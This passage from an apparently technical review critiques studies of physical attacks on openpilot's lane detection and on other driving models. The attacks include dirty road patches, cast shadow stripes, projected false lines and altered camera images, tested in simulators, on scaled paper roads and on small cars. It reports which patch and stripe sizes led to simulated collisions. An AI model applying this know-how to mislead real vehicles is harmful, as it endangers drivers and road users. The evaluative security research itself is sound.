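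A car's camera always sees a road patch at a shallow angle. From 1.3 m above the road, its line of sight to a spot 10 m ahead meets the surface at only about 7 degrees. The errors that Yuan and Zhang found at oblique angles are therefore a reason for caution about motion-model replay, but they don't apply to it directly. They attribute the worst error to pasted patches keeping their head-on appearance, whereas motion-model replay projects the patch onto the road and so compresses it as the camera would. A slanted view does not always weaken an attack either, since at distances of 1 to 3 m, printed patches seen at slants of 45 degrees or more did better than tests with pasted patches predicted.

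### Newer simulators made from recordings

comma.ai has since developed more capable ways of making recorded video respond to steering, though it uses them to train openpilot rather than to test attacks. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe two. The first, a reprojective simulator, estimates the distance to every point in an image, redraws those points from the car's new position and fills in the gaps. It therefore does not need to assume that everything lies flat on the road.

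The reprojected images still have errors, especially around objects that hide part of the scene and at night, when the lighting would look different from a new angle. Other cars do not react to the simulated car. To limit the errors, the researchers typically keep the simulated car within 4 m of the recorded position. That is far enough for the car to leave its lane, but it also restricts how far the car can get ahead of or behind the recording.

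They also found that the errors in the images grow with distance from the recorded path, and that a network can learn to use them to tell how far off course it is. To discourage this, they limit how much information the network can extract from the images. In an attack test, a network trained on warped images could use the same errors to steer back during a replay. These errors don't occur on a real road, so the replay would make the network look more resistant to attack than it is.

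The second simulator uses a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's new position. To test it, Goff and colleagues commanded a sideways movement of 0.5 m and used another network to measure the movement in the generated video. The average movement over 1,500 runs was in the right direction but smaller than commanded. The generator also receives real images from later in the recording, which help bring the simulated car back to a good position. This helps teach a network to recover from mistakes, but in an attack test it would counteract the attack. The generator would also have to reproduce the fine details of a patch in every image, but it works with compressed images of only 256 by 128 pixels.

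The results for openpilot 0.7.0 apply only in part to the newer software that Goff and colleagues describe. Its network still outputs lane lines, but only for display, and computes the desired curvature of the car's path directly from the images. A pattern on the road could still affect that curvature, but how often an attack bends the detected lane lines no longer predicts how the car will steer. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tested patches, including patches on the road, against openpilot 0.9.7, but in the rendered simulator MetaDrive.

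Researchers have also turned recordings into complete simulated scenes, for purposes other than testing road markings. *Cam2Sim* (2026) combines the CARLA simulator with camera images made by Gaussian splatting, and was tested on a recording of a 450 m residential street in Munich that has no lane markings. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructs drives from ordinary dashcam video, with a median position error within 10 cm on a set of test recordings. An error of that size would be acceptable for many purposes, but it is about a third of the local-road threshold. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) generates realistic camera images for traffic simulated in MetaDrive, and tests how driving software handles hostile maneuvers by other vehicles.

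Another weakness of generated images is that a generator trained only on real driving has few examples of a car veering out of its lane, because collecting a varied set of dangerous maneuvers on real roads is infeasible (*ReSim*, 2025).

A reconstructed scene may be the most promising replacement for motion-model replay, because testers could fix the patch to the road surface and render it from wherever the car goes. They would first need to check the rendered patches against photographs of printed ones at driving distances. Yuan and Zhang's reconstructions predicted a success rate of 42% at 3 m or more and within 15 degrees of head-on, but the printed patches achieved only 25%.

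## What happens when openpilot drives through an attack in a simulator?

A driving simulator renders every camera image from a virtual scene, so a test can continue after the car leaves its lane, when recorded video is no longer usable. Testers can also put a barrier or an oncoming truck next to the lane and see whether the car hits it. Openpilot does the driving, so the results depend partly on how well the software bridge between it and the simulator reproduces what happens in a real car.

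### Connecting openpilot to a simulator

Sato and colleagues used LGSVL, an open-source simulator built on the Unity game engine. LGSVL already worked with two self-driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, but not with openpilot, which uses a different messaging system and expects to run on its own windshield device. The researchers therefore wrote a bridge between LGSVL and openpilot.

The modified openpilot takes images from the LGSVL simulator instead of the device's camera. For each new image, it detects the lane, calculates the steering, and then sends steering commands. Openpilot controls only the steering, while a separate controller works the gas and brake to hold the car at a steady speed.

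Timing was harder to reproduce. In a car, a timer makes openpilot send 100 steering commands a second. The simulator could not render and send images fast enough to keep up, so the researchers switched the timer off. For each image, their bridge runs openpilot's control loop five times and applies each command to the simulated car for 0.01 seconds of simulated time. These add up to 0.05 seconds, the normal interval between images, so the car moves the right distance per image however long the computer takes.

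This method keeps events in order but removes delay, because the simulated world pauses while openpilot processes an image. A real car keeps moving, and at 29 m/s it travels 1.45 m in 0.05 seconds. Delay would make openpilot slower to follow a false line, but also slower to correct its course once it detects the true one, so it's unclear whether removing the delay helps or hurts the attack.

To put a patch on the simulated road, the researchers imported its image into Unity and applied a color mapping they had obtained in the simulator, LGSVL. A camera records different colors from those in the image file because the scene's lighting changes them. The mapping relates the two sets of colors, so that the detector receives roughly the shades the attack was designed to produce. It fits only LGSVL's lighting and virtual camera. The simulator runs therefore show what a patch does when its colors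 come out as planned, and whether a printed patch's colors do so has to be tested separately.

Researchers have since used other simulators with newer versions of openpilot. The shadow study connected version 0.9.5 to CARLA through a bridge, and the MetaDrive tests used version 0.9.7. The simulator, software version and attack all differed between studies, so any of them could explain a difference in results.

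### Dirty road patches at 45 and 65 mph

Sato and colleagues tested openpilot 0.6.6, set up for a Toyota RAV4, on a highway with a concrete barrier to the left of the lane and on a local road with a truck in the opposite lane. An attack succeeded if the car hit the barrier or the truck.

| | Highway | Local road |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 2.7 m |
| Speed | 65 mph (29 m/s) | 45 mph (20 m/s) |
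| Obstacle | Concrete barrier | Truck in the opposite lane |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Average largest deviation | 0.76 m | 0.55 m |
| Success time | 0.97 s | 1.36 s |

Without the patch, the car never hit anything, and its largest deviation averaged at most 0.018 m. The researchers presumably measured this after the car had settled in its lane, since some runs began almost 0.7 m from the center. Because the car drove so steadily without the patch, there is little doubt that the patch caused the collisions.

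The number of runs is unclear. The main text gives 180 per scenario (18 starting positions, each repeated 10 times), but the results table lists 100. There were no failures, but the repeats add little evidence because a simulator that waits for the software and holds the speed steady tends to produce nearly the same drive each time.

The 18 starting positions, which combined nine positions across the lane with two distances from the patch (50 and 100 m), also add less variety than one might expect. In the averaged paths, the car always steered toward the middle of the lane before deviating, so the patch took effect on cars that were already returning to much the same path. This is realistic for a car that has used lane centering for a while, but it does not test a car that reaches the patch off center or at an angle, for example just after a lane change.

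The collisions happened very close to the lane line. On the local road, the car collided about 0.27 m past the threshold for leaving the lane. On the highway, it hit the barrier after moving 0.76 m, only 2.5 cm past the 0.735 m threshold, so the barrier must have stood almost at the lane's edge. The highway collision rate therefore adds little information beyond the rate of leaving the lane. Many highways have a shoulder between the lane and the barrier, and a car would need to deviate much farther to cross it. We can't tell from these runs whether it would, because the barrier stopped the car.

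The patch measured 5.4 m by 70 m. It was as wide as two lanes of the local road and nearly twice as long as the longest patch in the researchers' comparison of lengths on recorded video. At the speeds tested, the car covers about 28 m during either success time, so a shorter patch might have produced the same collisions, but the runs used only one size.

On the local road, the simulated car took 1.36 seconds to drift 0.55 m, longer than the steering limit alone would explain. The earlier estimate, which assumes the steering turns at its full permitted rate, gives about 0.9 seconds for a car at 20 m/s. The simulated car therefore either steered less hard or turned less sharply than the simple motion model predicts. It still drifted that far more than a second before the average driver in the California handbook would have reacted.

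Unlike motion-model replay, the simulator shows what happens after a collision. On the highway, the car bounced off the barrier. On the local road, it hit the front of the truck, and both vehicles stopped. Sato and colleagues take this as a sign that the consequences could be severe, which is a fair reading of the truck collision. The barrier collision is harder to interpret because a physics engine made for games and vehicle dynamics only roughly models a crash.

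### One stripe of sunlight and two

MohajerAnsari, Domeke and colleagues (2024) tested openpilot in the CARLA simulator in three scenarios. In one, the car should turn left but goes straight and leaves the road. In another, it drifts across a two-way street into an oncoming vehicle. In the third, it veers toward the roadside and hits a bus station. These tests appear in *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, the first version of the study now titled *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*.

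A single stripe fooled the detector but did not take the car off course. In the left-turn scenario, the software treated the space between the stripe and the curb as the lane. When the curb bent left, the car followed it and made the turn correctly.

When a second stripe was added, the two stripes looked like the left and right edges of a lane, and openpilot stopped relying on the real edges. MohajerAnsari and colleagues conclude that the car will leave its course only if a false line encloses the space the car identifies as drivable.

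The stripe may instead have caused the false line on the screen and the change of course separately. The newer openpilot that Goff and colleagues describe displays lane lines but does not steer by them. If version 0.9.5 already worked this way, the single-stripe runs would show that the screen is a poor guide to where the car will go. To distinguish the explanations, testers would need to record the desired curvature of the path alongside the detected lines.

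The researchers tested stripes of several lengths at five speeds: 10, 15, 20, 35 and 60 mph. The table shows the number of speeds at which the attack succeeded, counted from the 2024 version. The last column counts only successes that came too quickly for a driver to prevent, by the researchers' 2.5-second limit.

| Stripe length | Left turn | Oncoming vehicle | Bus station | All scenarios | All scenarios, too fast for the driver |
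|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 20 m | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| 30 m | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| 40 m | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| 50 m | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| 60 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| 70 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

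The study's main result, an average success rate of 93.33% with the longest stripe, comes from 14 successes in 15 combinations of scenario and speed. The table marks each combination only as a success or a failure. One more failure would have lowered the rate to 86.67%, so the result is far less precise than two decimal places imply. The average also depends on which scenarios and speeds the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often the attack would work on a road.

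Longer stripes produced more crashes, but an attentive driver could have prevented most of the additional ones. Between 30 and 70 m, the number of successful attacks rose from 8 to 14, but the number that left the driver no more than 2.5 seconds to take over rose only from 7 to 8. None of the successful attacks at 10 mph was that fast. By the standard used for the dirty road patch, which counts only attacks too fast for the driver, the success rate with the longest stripe is 53% rather than 93%.

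A large share of the attack's successes with shorter stripes, including all five at 20 m, came from the left-turn scenario. It is an odd test for automated lane centering, which is meant to keep a car in its lane rather than turn it at an intersection. Although the runs with a single stripe show that the simulated car could make this turn, a driver turning left would normally steer, and would notice immediately if the car went straight on. Without that scenario, the attack succeeded in none of the 10 combinations at 20 m and 9 of the 10 at 70 m.

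The study's two versions give different stripe lengths. The 2026 version covers stripes of 25, 30 and 35 m and gives 93.33% as the average for 35 m. Its results for 25 m and 35 m match the 2024 results for 50 m and 70 m, respectively, at every speed in every scenario. The researchers probably halved the lengths and kept the original runs, perhaps because they had found a scaling error.

Some times from the 2024 version fit this explanation. In the bus station scenario at 35 mph, the researchers report 1.59 seconds for a 50 m stripe and 2.23 seconds for a 70 m stripe. At that speed a car covers 25 m in 1.59 seconds and 35 m in 2.23 seconds, half the stripe's stated length in each case. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers calculated the times from the distance between the car's first deviation and the outcome, which may differ from the stripe's length. The difference matters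 because a 35 m stripe is much easier to imagine on a residential street than a 70 m one.

None of these runs included a driver. To find out whether people would notice the stripes, MohajerAnsari and colleagues showed 60 licensed drivers videos from CARLA and asked them to press a key when something seemed wrong. The reported missed detection rate was 80% in clear weather and 85% on a wet road, compared with 86% in clear weather without any stripes.

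The 86% rate for the road without an attack is hard to interpret. Under the study's definition, a missed detection includes mistaking normal conditions for an attack, so 86% of the responses to an ordinary road would have been false alarms. If 86% is instead the share of people who pressed nothing, people responded almost the same way with and without the stripes, which would support the claim that drivers overlook them. The study also reports an average stealthiness of 83.6%, which appears to be the mean of all three rates, including the one without an attack. If so, it does not measure how well the attack stays hidden.

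CARLA's own autopilot, set to a cautious mode, drove the car in those videos, so the participants judged an unusual shadow without seeing the car begin to follow it. A driver who overlooks the stripes may still notice the steering wheel turning.

### Brakes, steering and light

Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the LGSVL runs left out lane departure warning, adaptive cruise control, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB). AEB is the most important omission because it is meant to prevent or soften a collision when the driver does nothing.

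A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much AEB could have helped. If the car had braked at 8 m/s², about as hard as a car can on dry asphalt, from the moment the attack took effect, it would have slowed from 29 to about 21 m/s in 0.97 seconds on the highway, and from 20 to about 9 m/s in 1.36 seconds on the local road. This calculation ignores that slowing down would also reduce the sideways drift. A real system would brake later, because it activates only when a collision looks likely. AEB might therefore have made the crash with the truck much less violent, but it would have had very little time to prevent either collision.

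Sato and colleagues also cite a finding that automatic emergency braking in popular cars fails to avoid a crash 60% of the time. Judging by its title, the cited article is about pedestrians, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the braking prevents crashes with barriers and trucks.

The runs included openpilot's own steering limit, because the software applies it before sending a command, but they left out the car's steering system. The bridge applied each command directly to the simulated car. In a real car, the command goes to a power steering unit that has its own delays and limits. If that unit turned the wheels later or less than openpilot commanded, the attack would take longer, and so would openpilot's attempt to steer back.

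Simulating light accurately is a bigger problem when testing shadow attacks than when testing patches. Rendered images don't show the effects of a dirty windshield, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not vary the camera's exposure, which openpilot's device adjusts automatically.

Real shadows also have soft edges. The sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so a shadow's edge blurs by roughly 9 cm for every 10 m between the road and the object casting the shadow. A 16 cm gap, the width the shadow study gives for a lane line, could not produce a fully bright stripe if it were more than about 17 m from the road along the sun's rays. A simulator that treats the sun as a single point, a common shortcut in computer graphics, draws sharp, fully bright stripes at any distance. Researchers whose tests depend on the contrast of a narrow stripe should therefore report how their simulator models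 sunlight.

The CARLA runs also assume suitable sunlight. The 2026 version estimates how often strong enough sunlight would cast a stripe at least 25 m long at five US locations. The annual medians range from about 2% to 17% of daylight, depending on the location and the object's height. These figures assume a suitable place for the object, so they don't measure how many roads would be at risk.

### Shadows that nobody placed

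Road patterns can mislead lane detectors even when nobody is attacking them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested lane detectors on shadows, reflections, tire marks and other things that can look like lane lines in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*. They chose their categories partly by checking American and British crash databases, which both record shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked visibility as factors in crashes.

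Photographs of such scenes are hard to collect in quantity, so the researchers built 94 scenes in CARLA, covering 14 types of illusion at five levels of severity. This let them render the same scene with and without the illusion. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, has 40,000 clean images for training detectors and 50,292 for testing.

The illusions lowered the detectors' accuracy by 5.27% on average and their F1 score by 10.49%. The larger drop in F1 is expected if this benchmark, like TuSimple, gives no credit for lines below a fixed accuracy. Shadows lowered accuracy the most, by 7.20%. This is consistent with the shadow study's premise that lane detectors are vulnerable to light on the road, although both studies relied on CARLA to simulate daylight.

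Zhang and colleagues also ran closed-loop simulations with openpilot and LMDrive, a driving model that takes written instructions as well as camera images. Both made wrong decisions that led to accidents. This is evidence that an ordinary shadow or reflection can cause a simulated crash, but it is much weaker evidence of how often one would, because the benchmark's scenes are meant to be difficult.

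In a separate test, the researchers asked questions about lanes to models that combine images and language. A GPT model scored the answers, and the illusions lowered the average score by only 2.03%. This small drop does not show that such models drive more safely, because a model can describe a lane correctly and still steer badly.

These results suggest a better control for attack tests. For a negative shadow, the benign run would use a clear road or a plain shadow. A third run with an irregular natural shadow, such as a tree's, would help separate the effect of the attacker's design from openpilot's ordinary trouble with shadows. If the tree's shadow also pushed the car off course, the attack would be exploiting a general fault, and a fix for the attack alone would not protect drivers from natural shadows. Zhang and colleagues propose a training method to defend against this kind of illusion.

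### Models that steer directly

Some researchers have attacked driving models that have no separate lane detector. These end-to-end models turn camera images into steering, gas and brake, or into a path for the car to follow. In an early example from 2019, Boloor and colleagues painted black lines on virtual roads in CARLA. The lines changed the car's path, according to a summary by MohajerAnsari and colleagues. The lines did not have to look like lane lines, because the model had learned to steer from whole images and could react to anything in them.

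In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two later end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA. They altered the camera images, not the road, in three ways. One attack blurred the images, as loud sound can do by shaking a camera's stabilizer. Another added colored strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference. The third changed pixels slightly so that the software would detect objects that weren't there. The researchers did not alter the data the models received from other sensors.

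CARLA ran in synchronous mode at 20 steps a second, which means that it waited for the model's response before moving on, much as LGSVL waited for openpilot. The models drove a single 1,130 m route through heavy traffic. Sahu and colleagues scored each drive with

$$DS = R \times P$$

where *R* is the percentage of the route that the car completed and *P* is a penalty that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies *P* by 0.5, one with another vehicle by 0.6 and one with a fixed object by 0.65. Running a red light multiplies it by 0.7 and running a stop sign by 0.8. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

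In the worst case, an attack lowered the driving score by 99%, but the score does not show what went wrong. A car that would otherwise have scored 100 could lose 99% by hitting nine other vehicles along the way, or by stopping for good after 11 m, possibly without leaving its lane.

For this reason Sahu and colleagues also measured the deviation from the lane center at every step:

$$L_{\text{dev}} = \left|(\mathbf{p}_{\text{car}} - \mathbf{p}_{\text{lane}}) \cdot \mathbf{n}\right|$$

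Here **p**<sub>car</sub> is the car's position, **p**<sub>lane</sub> is the corresponding point on the center of the lane, and **n** is a vector of length 1 pointing straight across the lane. The product keeps only the sideways part of the distance between the two points.

This distance includes any offset the model has without an attack, unlike the lateral deviation used for the dirty road patch, which is measured from a benign run. A model that normally drives 0.3 m off center has an *L*<sub>dev</sub> of 0.3 m before any attack begins, so only the increase over a benign run reflects the attack's effect. Averaging over a route can also hide a brief but dangerous deviation. If a car takes 200 seconds to finish the route and spends 3 of them 2 m farther from the center than usual, its average deviation rises by only 0.03 m. The largest deviation, which Sato and colleagues reported, would reveal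 the error.

Sahu and colleagues report that attacks on Transfuser and Interfuser caused catastrophic failures even when only some of the images were altered. They tried attacks at intervals of 1, 4 and 11 steps, the last of which leaves more than half a second between altered images. An error in a single image barely moves a car driven by openpilot 0.7.0, but that result depends on openpilot's steering limit, which Transfuser and Interfuser don't have. These two models also control the gas and brake, and one mistaken decision to accelerate or stop in heavy traffic can end a drive even if the car stays in its lane.

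The results come from one route, and the attacks altered the camera images directly instead of changing a physical scene, so we can learn little from them about markings on a road. They do show how much the driving software matters. Sahu and colleagues also built a detector for altered images that runs alongside the driving model without needing access to its internal calculations.

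## What do printed patches on scaled roads add?

In the LGSVL runs, the patch's colors came out as planned because the researchers had fitted them to the simulator's light and camera. A scaled road testbed adds a physical printer, lamps and camera. The printer may print a gray too dark, the light may fall from one side, and the camera may change its exposure. A model road also fits in a laboratory, and Sato and colleagues built one because they could not ethically or legally lay a patch on a public road.

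### Why a small road can look like a large one

Suppose a camera looks straight ahead from a height *H* above a flat road. A point on the road at a distance *Z* ahead and *X* to the side appears in the image at

$$u = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad v = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where *u* and *v* are its sideways and downward distances from the image center in pixels, and *f* is the focal length in pixels. Dividing *X*, *Z* and *H* by 12 leaves both ratios unchanged, so the point falls on the same pixel. A lane 30 cm wide, seen from 11 cm above the paper, therefore fills the image just as a 3.6 m lane does from 1.3 m. This works only if all three lengths shrink by the same factor.

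A scaled road can look blurrier to a camera than a real one because the road shrinks but the lens does not. A spot 7 m ahead of a real car is only 58 cm away on a 1:12 model. Assuming the lens has a 2 mm opening and focuses far away, it smears each point of the model over about 2 mm, which corresponds to 2.4 cm on a full-size road. For any opening, the blur is 12 times as large, relative to the road, as it would be outdoors. A 2.4 cm blur would hardly affect a lane line 10 cm wide, but it could soften the finer details of a patch. A camera that refocuses at close range avoids most of this blur.

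### The dirty road patch on paper

Sato and colleagues printed an overhead photograph of a road on ledger-size sheets and joined them into a long, straight road at 1:12 scale. They printed the patch on an office color laser printer and laid it on top. It was 40 cm wide and 1 m long, equivalent to 4.8 m by 12 m on a real road. They mounted an EON, the windshield device that ran openpilot at the time, on a tripod, placed to match its position in a Toyota RAV4 on a 3.6 m highway lane.

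With the printed patch, openpilot requested a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with the 23.4 degrees predicted from its response to the digital patch seen from the same position. Without the patch, it requested 0.9 degrees to the right. This is good evidence that the patch still misleads the detector after printing, and in the intended direction.

The close match between the two angles matters less than it seems, because openpilot 0.7.0 can change the steering by at most 1.25 degrees per image. Starting from straight ahead, the car would need about 16 images to reach 20 degrees and about 20 to reach 24.5, so it would follow the same path for the first 0.8 seconds whichever angle openpilot requested. The attack must keep openpilot requesting a large angle in the right direction from image to image.

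In the tripod test, openpilot requested a sharp turn, but the camera stood still, so the next image showed the same view. This made the test open-loop, and it could not show whether the request would continue once a car began to turn. Sato and colleagues treat the steering angle as equivalent to lateral deviation, reasoning that a large deviation comes from a series of large steering requests. But they measured the requests one view at a time, and a real car would have to receive them in sequence while moving to deviate that far.

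A still camera may also make the detector's output steadier than it would be in a moving car, where the view keeps changing. The detector carries over numbers from one image to the next, and on a tripod each image shows the same view, so the output has time to settle.

The researchers moved the camera to 45 positions, combining five distances from the patch, equivalent to 5 to 9 m on a real road, with nine positions across the lane. In their table, openpilot's steering requests range from 23.2 to 26.1 degrees to the left, though the paper's text gives 23.4 to 26.0 degrees. The narrow range suggests that the patch's effect does not depend on one exact camera position.

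The positions still cover only a small part of an attack. A car at 29 m/s travels the 4 m between the farthest and nearest positions in about three images, but the detector has to be wrong for about 15 or 16 images in a row. The camera had not yet reached the patch at any of the 45 positions. Sato and colleagues also filmed while moving the device by hand, and they report that the detected lines stayed bent to the left. Those videos cover a wider range of views, but the device did not follow the path openpilot would have steered.

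The patch's length is another reason not to treat the steering angle as a successful attack. In motion-model replay, patches covering 12 m of road failed in about a third of scenarios, even though openpilot presumably requested a sharp turn in many of them. The miniature test used the same length, so a car given that steering angle might start to turn, then pass the patch and recover.

### Ink, lamps and exposure

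As in the simulator, Sato and colleagues corrected the patch's colors in advance. They measured how printing and photographing together changed shades of gray, then adjusted the patch image to compensate.

The test therefore shows what a corrected patch does with one printer model and one camera model. To measure how much error the attack could tolerate, the researchers would have to print the same patch without the correction, or correct it for one printer and print it on another. The correction also covers the printer, the camera and the light together, so we can't tell from the result which of them would interfere most with the attack.

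The researchers varied the light separately, using two studio lamps, the ceiling light and a window with blinds to create 12 conditions. They used a phone app to measure the brightness in lux, the standard unit for light falling on a surface.

| Conditions | Brightness | Steering request with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ten brightest | 252 to 1,210 lux | 23.9 to 24.5 degrees left |
| Room lights off, blinds open | 160 lux | 20.7 degrees left |
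| Room lights off, blinds closed | 15 lux | 20.2 degrees left |

Lighting the road mainly from one side made almost no difference. Openpilot requested 24.4 degrees with only the right studio lamp on at full power, and 24.5 with only the left. The study reports only one reading without the patch, 0.9 degrees to the right. A reading without the patch in each lighting condition would have been a better control, especially in the dimmest light, where the detector might do worse even on a clean road.

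These readings also indicate how repeatable the testbed is. At 426 and 503 lux, openpilot requested 24.3 and 24.5 degrees. In the test of 45 positions, at 471 lux, it requested 25.6 degrees from the lane center at 7 m. If the lighting tests used that position, as seems likely, setting up the equipment again changed the result by about a degree. The digital prediction differed from the first printed result by a similar amount, 1.1 degrees, so the 4.7% error that Sato and colleagues report may be partly luck.

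Sato and colleagues attribute the steady results to the EON's automatic exposure. The camera lets in more light when the scene is dim and less when it is bright, and its images looked similar in all but the two darkest conditions. They point out that automatic exposure helps the attack as well as normal lane detection.

The brightest laboratory condition was about 1% as bright as direct sunlight. A table in the study lists about 111,000 lux for bright sunlight, about 20,000 for shade under a clear blue sky, and 1,000 to 2,000 as typical of midday under an overcast sky. Automatic exposure can probably compensate for much of the difference in overall brightness, but it can't remove the glare of a low sun from a glossy surface or the hard shadow of a bridge across half the patch.

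The stationary camera, on its tripod, also avoids the motion blur that a camera in a moving car would get in dim light, when cameras typically keep the shutter open longer. If the shutter stays open for a hundredth of a second, a car at 29 m/s moves 29 cm during the exposure. The result at 15 lux is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a car driving at dusk.

Paper also differs from a road surface. A printed photograph of asphalt is flat, and the shadows between its stones stay fixed, while those on real asphalt change as the sun moves. A patch lying on the road also has edges, wrinkles and tire marks. The office printer's resolution is unlikely to be the main limitation, because at a typical 600 dots per inch, each dot represents about half a millimeter of full-size road.

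### A camera that moves along the road

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* describes a testbed with a moving camera. The researchers built a model road 1.65 m long and 45 cm wide, and shone a lamp through two openings in a panel to cast two parallel bright stripes on it. A Comma 3X, a newer comma.ai device than the EON, ran openpilot 0.9.5. A pipe connected the device to a magnet beneath a panel, and the researchers moved the device along the road by sliding a second magnet across the top of the panel by hand.

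At the starting point, openpilot detected the true lane lines. Farther along, it mistook the right-hand stripe for a lane line and placed the lane between that stripe and one of the true lines. It then mistook the left-hand stripe for a line too, and showed the lane between the two stripes. The simulated attacks had also worked only when two stripes enclosed a false lane.

The researchers repeated the run with stripes of different brightness. At about 40 lux, the device traveled 63.5 cm before openpilot first detected a stripe as a lane line. At about 757 lux, it traveled 10.16 cm. These distances are exactly 25 and 4 inches, so the second decimal place probably comes from converting units rather than from precise measurement, but the difference between the distances is far larger than any rounding error.

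Brightness had little effect on the dirty road patch but a large effect here. This is probably because Sato and colleagues' lamps lit the patch and the road together, so automatic exposure could compensate. Brightening only the stripe increases its contrast with the road, which exposure can't cancel. Contrast would therefore be a more useful measure than the stripe's brightness alone. By the figures in Sato and colleagues' table, sunlit ground receives about five and a half times as much light as open shade, and a laboratory test could reproduce that ratio without matching the brightness of sunlight.

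The magnet alone determined the device's path, so this was also an open-loop test. The researchers write that the stripes caused openpilot to deviate from the original lane markings, but it was the lane on openpilot's display that moved. As in the simulator runs, the displayed lane may not show where the car would steer. Recording the steering request, as Sato and colleagues did, would have given stronger evidence.

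The model also shrinks the road unevenly. The researchers scaled the street's width by 1:8, from 3.6 m to 45 cm, but its length by about 1:30, from 50 m to 1.65 m. They scaled the dashes of the lane line the same way. To a camera at one-eighth of its normal height, the street would appear to have its normal width but end after 13 m, and the dashes would appear 0.8 m long instead of 3 m.

Some of the results therefore have two possible full-size equivalents. The stripes were about 64 cm long, which is 5 m at 1:8 and 19 m at 1:30. In the study's tests on edited images, only stripes longer than 10 m consistently misled all three detectors, so the miniature stripes are long enough at 1:30 but not at 1:8. Openpilot detected the brightest stripe 53 cm earlier than the dimmest. For a car at 20 m/s, that is a lead of 0.2 seconds at 1:8 and 0.8 seconds at 1:30.

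A run along the same road without the stripes would also help. Openpilot is designed for roads that continue into the distance, so it may lose the true lines near the end of such a short road even without the stripes.

### Scaling the motion

A moving camera's speed must be reduced by the same factor as the road to record the same sequence of images as a camera in a car. Times stay the same, because the software still processes 20 images a second and the driver still has 2.5 seconds. The table gives the values for a 1:12 model of the highway scenario.

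| Quantity | Real road | 1:12 model |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 30 cm |
| Speed | 29 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
| Distance traveled between images | 1.45 m | 12 cm |
| Deviation that counts as leaving the lane | 0.735 m | 6.1 cm |
| Distance traveled in 2.5 seconds | 72.5 m | 6 m |
| Example limit on sideways acceleration | 3 m/s² | 0.25 m/s² |

Under the kinematic bicycle model, a car's heading changes at a rate of (*v*/*L*) tan *φ*, where *v* is its speed, *L* its wheelbase and *φ* the angle of its front wheels. Dividing both *v* and *L* by 12 leaves that rate unchanged. A 1/12-scale car driven at one-twelfth the speed of a full-size car therefore follows the same path at one-twelfth the size, if it turns its front wheels by the same angles at the same moments. In principle, it could show how many seconds an attack would take on the full-size car.

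The model road has to be long enough, though. The shadow testbed, at 1:8 scale, represents 13 m of street, which a car at 20 m/s covers in about 0.66 seconds. By the earlier estimate, a device that steered itself would reach the end of the road before drifting as far as the local-road threshold.

Tire behavior does not scale as well. Sideways acceleration falls by a factor of 12 but gravity does not, so the tires use much less of their available grip. They hardly slip, so the model car goes almost exactly where its wheels point, unlike a real car at highway speed. It would respond too readily both to an attack and to openpilot's corrections.

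A tester could instead keep the ratio of sideways acceleration to gravity the same as on the highway. The speed then falls only by a factor of the square root of 12, from 29 to 8.4 m/s, and everything happens about three and a half times as fast. The lane detector would have to process 69 images a second to receive the same sequence as on the highway. Unless the software runs faster, no single speed reproduces both the images and the load on the tires.

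At the steering ratio assumed earlier, openpilot 0.7.0's limit lets the front wheels turn by less than a tenth of a degree per image. The small motor in a model car can turn its wheels much faster, so testers would also have to add the limit and the real car's steering delay in software. Even then, the motor might not follow such small steps accurately.

### Small cars that steer themselves

A small vehicle that steers by its own camera allows closed-loop tests with real light and real motion. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested attacks on two such vehicles, the Waveshare JetRacer and the Yahboom X3, and took its measurements from the Yahboom. Neither vehicle ran openpilot. A neural network used the lower half of each camera image to predict a target point on the road, and a simple controller steered toward it.

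In one of the attacks, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track. Each trial consisted of 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds with the projector on. The researchers ran 10 trials and measured how far the steering value was from its average in a drive without an attack. The mean deviation was 0.274 with the false lines and 0.018 without them. These figures appear to be on the controller's own scale rather than in degrees.

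The published 95% confidence interval, 0.226 to 0.322, looks too narrow. With 10 trials and the reported standard deviation of 0.125, the usual formula gives about 0.18 to 0.36. Even the wider interval is well above 0.018, so the projected lines clearly affected the steering.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure the car's path, so it is unknown how far the false lines moved it. They acknowledge that their measures do not directly capture lane departures, collisions or recovery. The steering measure also ignores direction, so a car that swerves left and right by equal amounts can score the same as one that turns steadily off the track. At the stated speed of 1 to 2 m/s, the car travels 8 to 16 m in 8 seconds. Unless the false lines were that long, the average includes driving on track without them.

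The vehicle limits the comparison with a real car. The Yahboom's mecanum wheels have rollers that let it move in any direction, so its path need not follow the bicycle model. The researchers also found that its steering became unstable above 3 m/s even without an attack, which made an attack's effects harder to distinguish. An overhead camera would be a simple way to measure the car's lateral deviation, which could then be compared with the lane width.

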